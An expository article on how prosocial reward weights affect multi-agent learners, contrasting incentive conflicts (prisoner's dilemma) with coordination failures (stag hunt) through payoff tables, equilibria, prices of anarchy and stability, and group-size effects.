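# Which Failures Prosocial Rewards Fix: Incentive Conflicts and Coordination Failures among Agents

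## Games, equilibria and prosocial rewards

A prosocial reward is an objective under which an agent counts the rewards of other agents as partly its own. Economists have long used such objectives to model altruism in people. Machine-learning researchers build them into artificial agents that share an environment, hoping that the agents will do better as a group than selfish ones would.

Prosocial rewards sometimes help a group of agents, and how much they help depends on what was holding the group back. Each agent may gain by letting the others down. In a fishery, for example, every boat profits from one more catch, so nobody holds back, although all would be better off if everyone did. Or cooperation may suit every agent as long as the others cooperate too, but the group still fails because no agent will risk being the only one who tries. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions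 whose results depend on what others decide, has exact terms for both problems.

### Payoff tables

A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a rule that gives every player a reward for every combination of actions. The smallest useful case has two players, each with two actions, cooperate and defect. It is symmetric, meaning that the players could swap places without changing anything, so four numbers describe its rewards. Each player gets R when both cooperate and P when both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S.

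The most famous such game is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version by Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), a player who defects earns 1, and a player who cooperates gives the other player 3. Two cooperators get 3 each, and two defectors get 1 each. A defector facing a cooperator gets both amounts, 4 in total, and the cooperator gets nothing. In each cell below, the row player's payoff comes first.

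| Prisoner's dilemma | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the stag hunt, two people each choose between hunting a stag, which takes both of them, and foraging for mushrooms, which either can do alone. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) tests learning agents on a version in which hunting together gives each player 2 and foraging gives 1 whatever the other player does. A player who hunts alone is gored and loses an amount that the experimenters varied. If that loss is 2 and hunting counts as cooperating, then R = 2, T = P = 1 and S = −2.

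| Stag hunt | Other hunts | Other forages |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt** | 2, 2 | −2, 1 |
| **Forage** | 1, −2 | 1, 1 |

In both games it hurts to cooperate with a defector. Only in the prisoner's dilemma does it also pay to defect on a cooperator.

### Equilibria and what they cost

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. We can find the equilibria of a small game by checking each cell of its payoff table for a player who would gain by switching. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because a player who switches to defection goes from 3 to 4. The cells where only one player cooperates are not equilibria either, because the cooperator can go from 0 to 1 by defecting. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, since a player who switches alone goes from 1 to 0, but both players prefer mutual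 cooperation.

The stag hunt has two. If both hunt, a player who leaves to forage drops from 2 to 1. If both forage, a player who sets off after the stag drops from 1 to −2. (There is also an equilibrium in which each player randomises, hunting three times in four. Peysakhovich and Lerer ignore equilibria of this type as extremely unstable.)

Welfare is the sum of all players' rewards. Computer scientists use two ratios to compare the best welfare a game allows with the welfare of its equilibria. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) defines the price of anarchy as the best possible welfare divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium, and the price of stability as the best possible welfare divided by the welfare of the best equilibrium. A ratio of 1 means that the equilibrium achieves the best possible welfare.

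| | Best welfare | Welfare at equilibrium | Price of anarchy | Price of stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 4 or 2 | 2 | 1 |

(The randomising equilibrium of the stag hunt pays each player 1 on average, the same as foraging, so counting it leaves both prices alone.)

The price of stability is the more informative measure here. It is 3 in the prisoner's dilemma, so no stable outcome comes near the best one, but 1 in the stag hunt, so the hunters could stay at their best outcome if they reached it.

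The exact size of either ratio is not very informative, though. Apt and Schäfer point out that both change when every payoff rises by the same constant. Adding 1 to each number in the tables above lowers the price of anarchy from 3 to 2 in the prisoner's dilemma and from 2 to 1.5 in the stag hunt, although the players' incentives stay the same. As long as the welfare figures stay positive, adding a constant does not change whether a ratio equals 1 or exceeds it.

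Once agents care about each other, measuring how well the group does requires choosing which rewards to add up. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, compute both prices from the original costs, leaving out the altruistic part, on the ground that a system's performance does not depend on how its members perceive it. This convention is sensible because otherwise a group could appear to improve without changing anything it does, just because its members took more pleasure in each other's rewards.

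### Agents that learn from reward

A reinforcement learning agent does not start with the payoff table. It has a policy, a rule that maps what it observes to what it does. It tries actions, receives rewards, and shifts the policy towards the actions that were rewarded. The simplest way to put several such agents into one environment is independent learning, in which each agent learns as if it were alone and treats the others as part of its surroundings. Each agent takes the others' present behaviour as given and improves its own response to it.

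Each agent's environment includes other agents that are also learning, so an action that brought a high reward yesterday may not do so today. Still, Peysakhovich and Lerer note that if independent learners each settle on a fixed, non-random choice, those choices form a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that could gain by changing only its own choice would still be learning. Equilibria therefore matter even for agents that don't reason about them. It also follows that independent learners cannot settle on mutual cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and that in a stag hunt they may settle on either both hunting stag or both hunting hare.

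*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) treats as established that pairs of agents making selfish updates converge to mutual defection in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where the same two players meet round after round. This outcome is not inevitable, because repetition allows strategies that answer defection with defection. In the same paper, a population of selfish learners reached nearly the best possible payoffs when its members learned at different speeds, but fell into unconditional defection when they all learned at the same speed.

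In a Markov game, agents act over many steps, and each action changes the situation for everyone. The earlier definitions still apply if "policy" replaces "choice" and "expected total reward" replaces "payoff". *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) defines the price of anarchy for Markov games in this way and classifies a Markov game as a social dilemma whenever that price exceeds 1. By this test, the stag hunt, with a price of anarchy of 2, is a social dilemma just as the prisoner's dilemma is, so the label alone does not distinguish coordination failures from incentive conflicts.

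### The prosocial reward

Peysakhovich and Lerer define a prosocial agent as one that maximises

(1 − α) × own reward + α × the other's reward.

The prosocial weight α is 0 for a selfish agent. At α = 1/2, the agent weighs its own reward and the other agent's equally, and at α = 1 it counts only the other agent's reward.

The effect on a symmetric two-player table is easy to work out. Where both players get the same payoff, any weighted average of the two is that payoff again, so R and P stay put. Only the lopsided cells change:

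- T becomes (1 − α)T + αS
- S becomes (1 − α)S + αT

With α = 1/10 for both players, the prisoner's dilemma payoffs T = 4 and S = 0 become 3.6 and 0.4, and the stag hunt payoffs T = 1 and S = −2 become 0.7 and −1.7. At α = 1/2, T and S are equal, at 2 in the prisoner's dilemma and −0.5 in the stag hunt, and the players have identical goals. A prosocial reward can change behaviour in such a game only by moving T and S towards each other.

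Keeping α at or below 1/2 ensures that a prosocial agent gives up reward only when the pair gains overall. Suppose an action lowers the agent's own reward by L and raises the other agent's by G. With weight α on the other's reward and 1 − α on its own, the agent takes the action if αG exceeds (1 − α)L. When α is at most 1/2, this requires G to be larger than L. Above 1/2, the agent may accept a loss larger than the other's gain. At α = 0.6, for example, it will give up 2 to bring the other agent 1.5, because 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 exceeds 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that an agent with α close to 1 may learn a policy that is bad for itself and wasteful for the pair. They ran their experiments with α = 0 and α = 1/2.

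### Larger groups

With more than two agents, "the other's reward" has to be replaced, usually by an average or a sum of rewards. The choice between them hardly matters for a pair but matters a great deal in a large group.

Agents that put half their weight on others' rewards can make opposite choices, depending on whether their objective averages or sums those rewards. Suppose there are seven agents, each with α = 1/2, and one of them can give up 1 unit of reward to give 1/2 to each of the other six, which would raise total welfare by 2. If its objective uses the average of the others' rewards, the agent weighs a loss of 1 against a gain of 1/2 and declines. If its objective uses the sum, the agent weighs a loss of 1 against a gain of 3 and accepts.

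Averaging spreads the weight α over the n − 1 other agents, so each gets α/(n − 1). To count everybody equally in a group of seven, an agent needs α = 6/7. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) state in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* that, in general, agents have the group's total reward as their common goal when each keeps 1/n of its own reward. The same arithmetic applies in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), where an agent at level 1 values its own and others' welfare equally, but the game becomes fully cooperative only when every agent's level is n − 1.

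*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) reports this kind of dilution in practice. One of its training methods averages over the other agents when determining which actions to reinforce. Any one agent's action therefore matters less as the group grows, and the method falls further behind agents that receive the others' true rewards. The second method, which adds the social term to the reward itself, did not show this dilution. The researchers retuned the weights for each group size, which can offset some of the effect, so the finding is only suggestive.

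Summing rewards also has a drawback, because it makes learning harder when there are many agents. If an agent puts weight 1/2 on its own reward and 1/2 on the total for a hundred agents, its own reward carries about 2 per cent of the combined weight, and its actions barely influence most of the reward it receives. Peysakhovich and Lerer expect the extra variance to slow learning, and they used the average in their five-player experiments. Willis and colleagues mention the related problem that rewards shared by a whole team can produce "lazy" agents, because no agent can tell what it contributed.

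The safest way to compare groups of different sizes is by the exchange rate, which is how many units of another agent's reward weigh as much as one unit of the agent's own. Willis and colleagues vary this rate from 20:1 down to 1:1 in their 2025 experiments. At a rate of 3:1, an agent keeps three quarters of its reward in a pair, but only one third in a group of seven.

### Converting between conventions

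Even for two players, authors define the weight differently. Chen and colleagues give each player (1 − γ) times its own payoff plus γ times the total. The total includes the player's own payoff, so the player's own payoff has weight 1 and the other's has weight γ. Dividing both weights by 1 + γ makes them add up to 1 and gives α = γ/(1 + γ). This changes no choice, because it scales the value of every option by the same factor. Apt and Schäfer add a multiple a of the total to the player's full payoff, which gives weights of 1 + a and a. Willis and colleagues let s be the share of its own reward that a player keeps.

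| Source | Objective for two players | Prosocial weight α | Value equal to α = 1/4 | Value equal to α = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | (1 − γ) × own + γ × total | γ/(1 + γ) | γ = 1/3 | γ = 1 |
| Apt and Schäfer | own + a × total | a/(1 + 2a) | a = 1/2 | a → infinity |
| Willis and colleagues | s × own + (1 − s) × other | 1 − s | s = 3/4 | s = 1/2 |

Setting γ to 1 gives full equality, whereas setting a to 1 is equivalent to α = 1/3. The formulas hold only for two players. Apt and Schäfer show that in larger groups, converting between a model that uses the total and one that uses the average depends on the number of players.

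### Valuing a reward and moving it

In the last row of the table, Willis and colleagues describe selfish players who sign a contract to hand over part of what they earn, rather than agents that care about each other. When both players sign, the arithmetic and the equilibria are the same as with a prosocial reward of α = 1 − s. The two arrangements are no longer equivalent when only one side takes part.

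A prosocial reward changes the behaviour of the agent that has it, whereas a transfer changes the behaviour of the agent that receives it. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma above only Ann is prosocial, with α = 1/2, and Bob is selfish. Ann maximises the average of the two payoffs, so she cooperates whatever Bob does. Bob defects and gets 4, while Ann gets 0. Now suppose instead that Ann is also selfish but has committed to giving Bob half of her payoff. She still defects whatever Bob does, because half of 4 is more than half of 3, and half of 1 is more than half of 0. If Bob defects too, he gets his own 1 plus half of her 1, which is 1.5. If he cooperates, he gets 0 plus half of her 4, which is 2. So he cooperates, and both finish with 2, twice what each would get from mutual defection without the transfer.

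A contract requires a currency that all parties value equally and a way to make promises binding, and either may be missing. A prosocial reward requires neither, but Willis and colleagues object that it relies on the agent's innate disposition and that a self-interested agent may have no reason to adopt one.

A prosocial agent must also know how the others are doing. Simulations usually give it the others' rewards as numbers, but Mohamed and colleagues object that nobody can see these numbers outside a simulation. Their agents watch what others do and estimate how much reward they would have received from the same experience. In Escape Room, a game in which some agents must give up some reward to pull a lever so that others can leave and receive a reward of 10, selfish learners never pulled it. The best of the estimating agents did as well as agents that could read the true rewards. In Commons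 Harvest, where agents must leave enough apples for the trees to recover, they produced twice as much as selfish learners but less than agents with the true rewards. Mohamed and colleagues attribute this gap to one large penalty in the game, which distorts the estimates.

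## Incentive conflict and coordination failure told apart

Incentive conflict and coordination failure have exact definitions in terms of the prices of stability and anarchy. A game has an incentive conflict if its price of stability exceeds 1, which means at least one agent would gain by leaving the best outcome. A game allows coordination failure if its price of stability is 1 and its price of anarchy exceeds 1. The best outcome is then an equilibrium, but the agents may be in a worse one.

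An incentive conflict is a property of a game, whereas a coordination failure depends on how particular agents play it. Two players who already hunt stag together have no coordination failure, even though the stag hunt allows one. The price of anarchy and the price of stability are calculated from the game, so they show only that a coordination failure is possible.

### Greed and fear

Computing the prices requires finding all the equilibria. Macy and Flache (2002) used a shortcut for symmetric two-player games, which Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts restate in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (2008). A player has one reason to defect, called greed, if exploiting a cooperator gives a higher payoff than cooperating with one (T > R), and another, called fear, if cooperating with a defector gives a lower payoff than defecting too (P > S). *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*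 measures the two as T − R and P − S, and uses the words only for these payoff differences, not for the players' feelings.

Chicken is the standard example of greed without fear, whereas the stag hunt has fear without greed. In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and swerving counts as cooperating. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) uses a version in which each driver gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4.

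| | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) | Equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 1 | both defect |
| Stag hunt | −1 | 3 | both hunt, or both forage |
| Chicken | 1 | −1 | one swerves, the other drives on |

Greed makes mutual cooperation unstable, because switching to defection raises a player's payoff from R to T. Fear makes mutual defection stable, because a player who switches to cooperation lowers their own payoff from P to S. As long as mutual cooperation has the highest welfare, a game with greed has an incentive conflict, whether or not it also has fear. A game with only fear allows coordination failure. With neither, cooperating is best whatever the other player does, so selfish agents cooperate without help.

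### Why learners defect in the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose an agent in the prisoner's dilemma believes that its partner will cooperate with probability q. Cooperating earns it 3q on average, and defecting earns 4q + (1 − q), which is 3q + 1. Defecting is better by 1 at every value of q, even when the agent is certain its partner will cooperate. Learning therefore leads to mutual defection from any starting point, and making the agents more trusting does not help.

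This argument assumes that agents look for the action with the highest payoff, as standard reinforcement learning algorithms do. Macy and Flache studied learners that aim only for a good enough payoff, defined by a fixed aspiration level. Such a learner repeats an action more often if the payoff beat that level and less often if it fell short. With the payoffs above and an aspiration of 2, mutual cooperation satisfies both players and mutual defection satisfies neither. When only one defects, only the defector is satisfied. Izquierdo and colleagues show that mutual cooperation is then the only outcome the pair can lock into, although each player would still get a higher payoff by defecting. They also show that small mistakes by the players can change the model's behaviour dramatically.

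### The belief threshold in the stag hunt

Peysakhovich and Lerer define a generalised stag hunt as a game in which R > T ≥ P > S. The condition R > T rules out greed, while P > S gives players a reason to fear cooperating. Because T ≥ P, a forager loses nothing when the other player hunts, so a mismatch hurts only the hunter. In the running example, T equals P. In his book *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms also allows T to be slightly larger than P, because a hare hunter has less competition for hares when the other player hunts stag.

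The middle condition excludes some games that resemble generalised stag hunts. Suppose two colleagues have to exchange files. Each gets 2 if both use the better program, 1 if both use the worse one, and 0 if they choose differently. They can get stuck on the worse program, so coordination failure is possible. But the game is not a generalised stag hunt, because T is 0 and P is 1, so the colleague who sticks with the worse program is also hurt when the other one switches.

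In a generalised stag hunt, the best choice depends on what an agent believes about its partner. If the partner hunts with probability q, hunting earns qR + (1 − q)S on average and foraging earns qT + (1 − q)P. Hunting is better when q(R − T) exceeds (1 − q)(P − S), which rearranges to

q > (P − S) / (R + P − T − S).

The right-hand side is the belief threshold, which is 0.75 in the running example. An agent that is 70 per cent sure its partner will hunt should forage, because hunting would earn 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8 on average and foraging earns 1. In a prisoner's dilemma, the formula never gives a number between 0 and 1, because no belief makes cooperation worthwhile.

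The threshold contains information that the prices do not. In the table below, R = 2 and T = P = 1, and only the payoff for hunting alone changes.

| S | Belief threshold | Price of anarchy | Price of stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| −2 | 0.75 | 2 | 1 |
| −8 | 0.9 | 2 | 1 |

S, the payoff for hunting alone, doesn't affect welfare once both players settle on hunting or both settle on foraging. But it strongly affects which of these outcomes they reach.

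Peysakhovich and Lerer show this with a simple model of learning. Each agent starts with a belief about how likely its partner is to hunt, chooses the better action given that belief, and updates the belief after seeing what the partner did. If both agents start above the threshold, both hunt, their beliefs rise, and they keep hunting. If both start below it, both forage, their beliefs fall, and they keep foraging. If one starts above and the other below, the hunter's belief falls while the forager's rises, and the result depends on whose belief crosses the threshold first. With a threshold of 0.75 and starting beliefs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, both agents start above it about 6 per cent of the time and both start below it about 56 per cent of the time. The sets of starting beliefs that lead to hunting and to foraging are the basins of attraction of the two equilibria.

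### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

In a 1988 book on how players choose among equilibria, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten distinguished payoff dominance from risk dominance, which can favour different equilibria in a stag hunt. An equilibrium is payoff dominant if every player earns more in it than in the others. Mutual hunting is always payoff dominant in a generalised stag hunt, because R exceeds P. Risk dominance concerns how safe an action is for a player who doesn't know what the other will do. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action does better when the partner is equally likely to take either. In the running example, a hunter facing such a partner earns 0 on average and a forager earns 1, so foraging is risk dominant. Foraging is risk dominant whenever the belief threshold is above 0.5, and hunting is risk dominant when it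 is below 0.5.

Economists have found that learning often favours the risk-dominant equilibrium, even when it gives everyone a lower payoff. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) contains the best-known result. In its model, actions with higher current payoffs spread through a finite population, but individuals occasionally switch at random. Suppose a hundred people play the running stag hunt. If all of them forage, about 75 have to switch to hunting by accident at the same time before hunting becomes the better choice. If all of them hunt, about 25 accidental foragers are enough to make foraging better. As accidents become rarer, 75 at once becomes less and less likely relative to 25 at once, and in the long run the population spends almost all its time foraging.

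The long run may be very long, though, since even 25 simultaneous accidents are unlikely when accidents are rare. Over shorter periods, the population's starting point matters more. The result also assumes that hunters and foragers are equally likely to have accidents. If foragers have them much more often, the population can end up hunting most of the time.

How agents learn can matter too, at least when they have more than two actions to choose from. *Individual and Cultural Learning in Stag Hunt Games With Multiple Actions* (Golman and Page, 2009) gives an example with a safe action that always yields 3 and two cooperative actions, each of which yields 1 plus 5 times the share of the population taking it. A cooperative action therefore beats the safe one once more than 40 per cent of the population takes it. Suppose 39 per cent take the first cooperative action, for a payoff of 2.95, 30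 per cent take the second, for 2.5, and 31 per cent take the safe one, for 3. Agents who work out the best response all move towards the safe action, and cooperation dies out. If agents instead copy others who do better than average, the first cooperative action spreads, because the average payoff is only about 2.83. It soon passes 40 per cent and takes over the population. Golman and Page prove that, in this class of games, copying leads to cooperation from every starting point from which best responses do, and from some others. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, both ways of learning lead to defection.

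### Hard cases

Chicken has a small incentive conflict. The drivers' total payoff is highest, at 6, when both swerve, but either could then gain by driving on. In each of the two equilibria where only one driver swerves, the total is 5, so the price of stability is 1.2, compared with 3 in the prisoner's dilemma.

The drivers also have a coordination problem, because each prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves. The belief threshold is 0.5, and a driver should swerve only if the other is *less* than 50 per cent likely to, so confidence in the partner leads a driver to defect, whereas it leads a stag hunter to cooperate. In a third equilibrium, each driver swerves half the time and earns 2 on average, and counting it raises the price of anarchy to 1.5. *Social efficiency deficit deciphers social dilemmas* analyses a population that evolves to this even mix of cooperators and defectors.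 With the payoffs used here, its members earn 1 less on average than they would if everyone cooperated.

Small changes to the payoffs can turn Chicken from an incentive conflict into a coordination problem. If S rises from 1 to 2 and T from 4 to 5, the game still has greed and no fear, but the pair now gets a total of 7 when one driver swerves and 6 when both do. The one-sided equilibria are now the best outcomes, so the price of stability is 1. Greed no longer implies an incentive conflict because mutual cooperation is no longer the best outcome. Leibo and colleagues exclude such games from their definition of a social dilemma by requiring 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other. *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* works out what identical players should do if they must use the same strategy. In this version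 of Chicken, they should each swerve with probability 7/8. Each then averages about 3.06, less than the 3.5 they would average if they could agree on who swerves.

In Battle of the Sexes, two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other a boxing match. Suppose each gets 3 at their own favourite, 2 at the other's, and 0 if they go to different places. Both ways of meeting are equilibria with a total of 5, the highest possible, so the price of stability is 1 and there is no incentive conflict as defined here. The two disagree about how to divide the total, but neither would gain by leaving the other. The stag hunt is easier because, as Peysakhovich and Lerer point out, both players rank the equilibria in the same order, so if one starts to learn the better one, the other has reason to follow.

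Battle of the Sexes also shows that the price of anarchy can depend on which equilibria we count. It is 1 if we count only the pure equilibria, in which neither player randomizes. It rises to about 2.1 if we include the mixed equilibrium, in which each player goes to their own favourite event with probability 3/5 and earns only 1.2 on average. Willis and colleagues make a similar point about a game in which two players need to choose the same action. All its pure equilibria are optimal, but players who don't know which one to aim for can still choose different actions.

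A single game can contain both failures. In Too Many Cooks in Prison, Willis and colleagues combine a three-player prisoner's dilemma with a penalty when everyone chooses the same action. They compare it to paying taxes when the government has only a limited number of good projects.

| Number who cooperate | Each cooperator gets | Each defector gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | – | 6 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4 | 7 |
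| 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

The group does best when exactly two players cooperate, for a total reward of 7, but either cooperator could then raise its own reward from 1.5 to 2.5 by defecting. The best equilibrium has a single cooperator and a total of 5, so the price of stability is 1.4. If each player instead keeps three fifths of its reward and splits the rest between the other two, no cooperator gains by defecting, and the best outcomes become equilibria. This removes the incentive conflict but leaves a coordination problem, because there are three such equilibria, one for each possible defector, and every player wants to be the defector. Willis and colleagues can remove the coordination problem too, but only if the players decide in advance who will defect and then give different shares to different partners. Each player can then keep at most three elevenths of its own reward.

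### What counts as a social dilemma

Researchers disagree about whether the stag hunt is a social dilemma. Leibo and colleagues count it as one because they accept either greed or fear as a reason to defect. *Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas* (Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge, 2024) uses the term even more broadly, to mean any interdependent decision in which individual rationality can lead to socially poor results.

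Peysakhovich and Lerer treat social dilemmas as a separate but related field because responding to past play can make cooperation stable in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but cannot create a better equilibrium in a stag hunt, where the best outcome is already stable. Golman and Page make the same distinction, noting that stag hunters can cooperate without any strategy for punishing defectors.

Willis and colleagues take a middle position, distinguishing strict from partial social dilemmas. In a strict social dilemma, each player's cooperation raises total welfare, everyone prefers universal cooperation to universal defection, and each player does better by defecting, whatever the others do. In a partial social dilemma, defecting only has to be better for a player against some of the others' choices. They class the prisoner's dilemma as strict, and Chicken and the stag hunt as partial.

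But their stag hunt differs from the running example. It has R = 4, T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. A player who hunts alone loses 1 and gives the forager 2 more, so total welfare rises from 2 to 3. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's version, hunting alone helps nobody and lowers the total from 2 to −1. Their version therefore fails the requirement that cooperation always raise welfare, so it is not even a partial social dilemma under this definition. An agent that weighs both players' rewards equally will always hunt in the game with S = 0, but in Peysakhovich and Lerer's version it will hunt only if it trusts its partner enough.

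Using "social dilemma" loosely can make evidence seem to apply more widely than it does. Willis and colleagues mention that prosocial rewards helped learning agents reach a better equilibrium "in a social dilemma called Stag Hunt". Stag Hunt is a social dilemma by their definition, but the result is little evidence about the prisoner's dilemma, which has no better equilibrium to reach.

The definition also affects when a problem counts as solved. Apt and Schäfer require only that a best outcome be an equilibrium, so by their standard a stag hunt needs no solution. Willis and colleagues require that cooperating be each player's best choice whatever the others do, so their stag hunt remains unsolved until the players share enough reward. The stricter standard is more useful for predicting what independent learners will do, because under Apt and Schäfer's a stag hunt has no problem even if both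 players always forage.

The distinction between strict and partial dilemmas also matters for reward-sharing contracts. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player can expect a selfish partner to defect, so a contract that makes both cooperate is attractive. Willis and colleagues note that in a partial dilemma, whether it is rational to sign depends on what a player expects the other to do. A driver in Chicken who is sure that the other will swerve expects a payoff of 4 without a contract and 3 with one, so has no reason to sign.

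## How much weight on others makes cooperation pay

In our running example of the prisoner's dilemma, a prosocial agent cooperates once it puts more than a quarter of its weight on its partner's reward. We can find the threshold for any symmetric two-player game by calculating the α needed to remove greed and the α needed to remove fear.

Suppose the partner cooperates. Cooperating then gives both players R. Defecting gives the agent T and the partner S, which a prosocial agent values at (1 − α)T + αS. Greed disappears when R is at least as large as this, which rearranges to

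α ≥ (T − R) / (T − S).

Now suppose the partner defects. Defecting too gives both players P, whereas cooperating is worth (1 − α)S + αT to the agent. Fear disappears when this is at least as large as P, or

α ≥ (P − S) / (T − S).

*The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (Salahshour and Couzin, 2025) derives the same greed and fear thresholds. An agent exactly at a threshold is indifferent. An agent above both prefers to cooperate whatever its partner does.

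| Game | Greed threshold | Fear threshold | Cooperating is always best if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1/4 | 1/4 | α > 1/4 |
| Chicken | 1/3 | below 0 | α > 1/3 |
| Stag hunt of Willis and colleagues (S = 0) | below 0 | 1/3 | α > 1/3 |
| Running stag hunt (S = −2) | below 0 | 1 | no α up to 1/2 |

A negative threshold means that even a selfish agent lacks that reason to defect. The two thresholds coincide in the prisoner's dilemma because cooperating costs the agent 1 and gives the partner 3, whatever the partner does. The agent therefore compares a gain of 3α with a loss of 1 − α in both cases. In the running stag hunt example, hunting alone costs the hunter 3 and gives the forager nothing, so caring about the forager gives the hunter no reason to hunt alone.

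Leibo and colleagues require that 2R exceed T + S, which is equivalent to a greed threshold below 1/2, so in any such game an agent that counts both players' payoffs equally will not exploit a cooperator. Their definition does not put a similar limit on fear. The fear threshold is below 1/2 only if T + S exceeds 2P, which is true in the prisoner's dilemma (4 against 2) but not in the running stag hunt (−1 against 2).

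### Making cooperation stable or making it everyone's best choice

Passing both thresholds is a demanding standard, and less weight on others is often enough to make the best outcome an equilibrium. Apt and Schäfer use this weaker standard. Their selfishness level is the smallest number a such that adding a times total welfare to every player's payoff makes a best outcome an equilibrium. Any larger a also works.

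To compute the level, suppose a player can raise its own payoff by g by deviating from the best outcome, which lowers total welfare by l. The player stays when a × l is at least g, so a must be at least g/l, a ratio Apt and Schäfer call the appeal factor of the deviation. In the running dilemma, a defector gains 1 and the total falls from 6 to 4, so the selfishness level is 1/2, which is equivalent to α = 1/4.

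Willis and colleagues define the self-interest level as the largest share of its own reward that each player can keep while cooperation is still best whatever the others do. In the running dilemma it is 3/4, which is again equivalent to α = 1/4. The two measures agree here because the cost and benefit of cooperating don't depend on the partner's choice. When they do, a bad equilibrium can remain after the best outcome has become stable.

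In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. If the numbers match, each player receives that amount. If they differ, the player who named the lower number receives that number plus 2, and the other receives the lower number minus 2. The pair does best when both name 100, for a total of 200. But each player does best by naming one less than the other, unless the other names 2, so the only equilibrium is for both to name 2, for a total of 4.

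A player who switches from 100 to 99 gets 101 instead of 100, while the total falls from 200 to 198. This switch has an appeal factor of 1/2, and no other switch has a larger one, so the selfishness level is 1/2, the same as in the running dilemma. At α = 1/4, it is an equilibrium for both players to name 100.

Both players naming 2 also remains an equilibrium at every weight below 1/2. A player who alone switches to a higher number loses 2 and gives the other player 2, so the total stays at 4. No player who values their own reward even slightly more than their partner's will do this. The price of anarchy therefore stays at 50, although the price of stability falls from 50 to 1. Two players who start with low numbers could stay there even though they care about each other.

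Apt and Schäfer considered measuring the smallest multiple at which *every* equilibrium is a best outcome, but found the idea unpromising because this multiple is often infinite. In one of their examples, two players get 1 each if both choose A and nothing otherwise. Both choosing B is an equilibrium however much they care about each other, since a player who switches alone changes nobody's reward. An infinite multiple is still useful here because it shows that no amount of concern for others will remove the bad equilibrium.

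Willis and colleagues add that even if the best outcome is the only equilibrium in which no player randomises, players may not reach it, because a player who doubts that the others will do their part may prefer to do something else. These doubts don't matter if cooperating is best whatever the others do. Making that true may require more weight on others, and in games like the running stag hunt no weight up to 1/2 achieves it.

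### How group size changes the requirement

Whether a larger group needs more concern for others depends on what happens to the benefits of cooperation as the group grows. Apt and Schäfer study a prisoner's dilemma with n players in which cooperating costs c and gives b to each of the other players. A defector gains c and lowers the total by b(n − 1) − c, so the selfishness level is

c / (b(n − 1) − c).

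With b = 3 and c = 1, the weight on others needed to make cooperation worthwhile is 1/2 for a pair but only 1/17 for a group of seven. Each cooperator helps more people in the larger group, so a small concern for each of them is enough.

In a public goods game, players contribute money to a pot. An organiser multiplies the pot by m and divides it equally among all n players. Contributing 1 returns m/n to the contributor, for a net loss of 1 − m/n, while the group as a whole gains m − 1. As long as m is no larger than n, the selfishness level is therefore

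(1 − m/n) / (m − 1).

If the organiser doubles the pot, the weight on others needed for cooperation is 1/3 for three players, 0.8 for ten and 0.98 for a hundred. A contributor's own share of the return shrinks as the group grows, so free-riding becomes more tempting. Apt and Schäfer note that experimental economists have seen people free-ride more in larger groups and less when the multiplier is higher. The price of stability doesn't reflect the effect of group size, because it equals the multiplier m for any number of players.

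Willis and colleagues generalise the dilemma in a third way, splitting a cooperator's gift of 3 equally among the other players, so the total benefit is the same for any group size. The table gives the highest exchange rate between another player's reward and the agent's own at which cooperating is still in the agent's interest. A larger number means that less concern for others is enough.

| Game | 3 players | 10 players | 100 players |
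|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator pays 1 and gives 3 to every other player | 6:1 | 27:1 | 297:1 |
| Cooperator pays 1 and splits 3 among the others | 3:1 | 3:1 | 3:1 |
| Public good with a multiplier of 2 | 4:1 | 2.25:1 | 2.02:1 |

Even at a constant exchange rate, players may have to give away nearly all of their reward. In the version with a split gift, each of three players can keep 3/5 of its reward and pass 1/5 to each of the others. In a group of a hundred, each player can keep only about 3 per cent, because it must give a share to each of the 99 others.

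Players can keep more of their rewards if each of them affects only a few others. In what Willis and colleagues call the cyclical version, a cooperator's whole gift of 3 goes to the next player in a circle. If three players each pass equal shares to the other two, each can again keep 3/5 of its reward, but half of what it passes on goes to a player whose choices never affect it. If each player instead passes a quarter of its reward to the one player whose cooperation benefits it, a cooperator loses 3/4 and gets back a quarter of 3, which is also 3/4. Everyone can therefore keep 3/4, however large the circle is.

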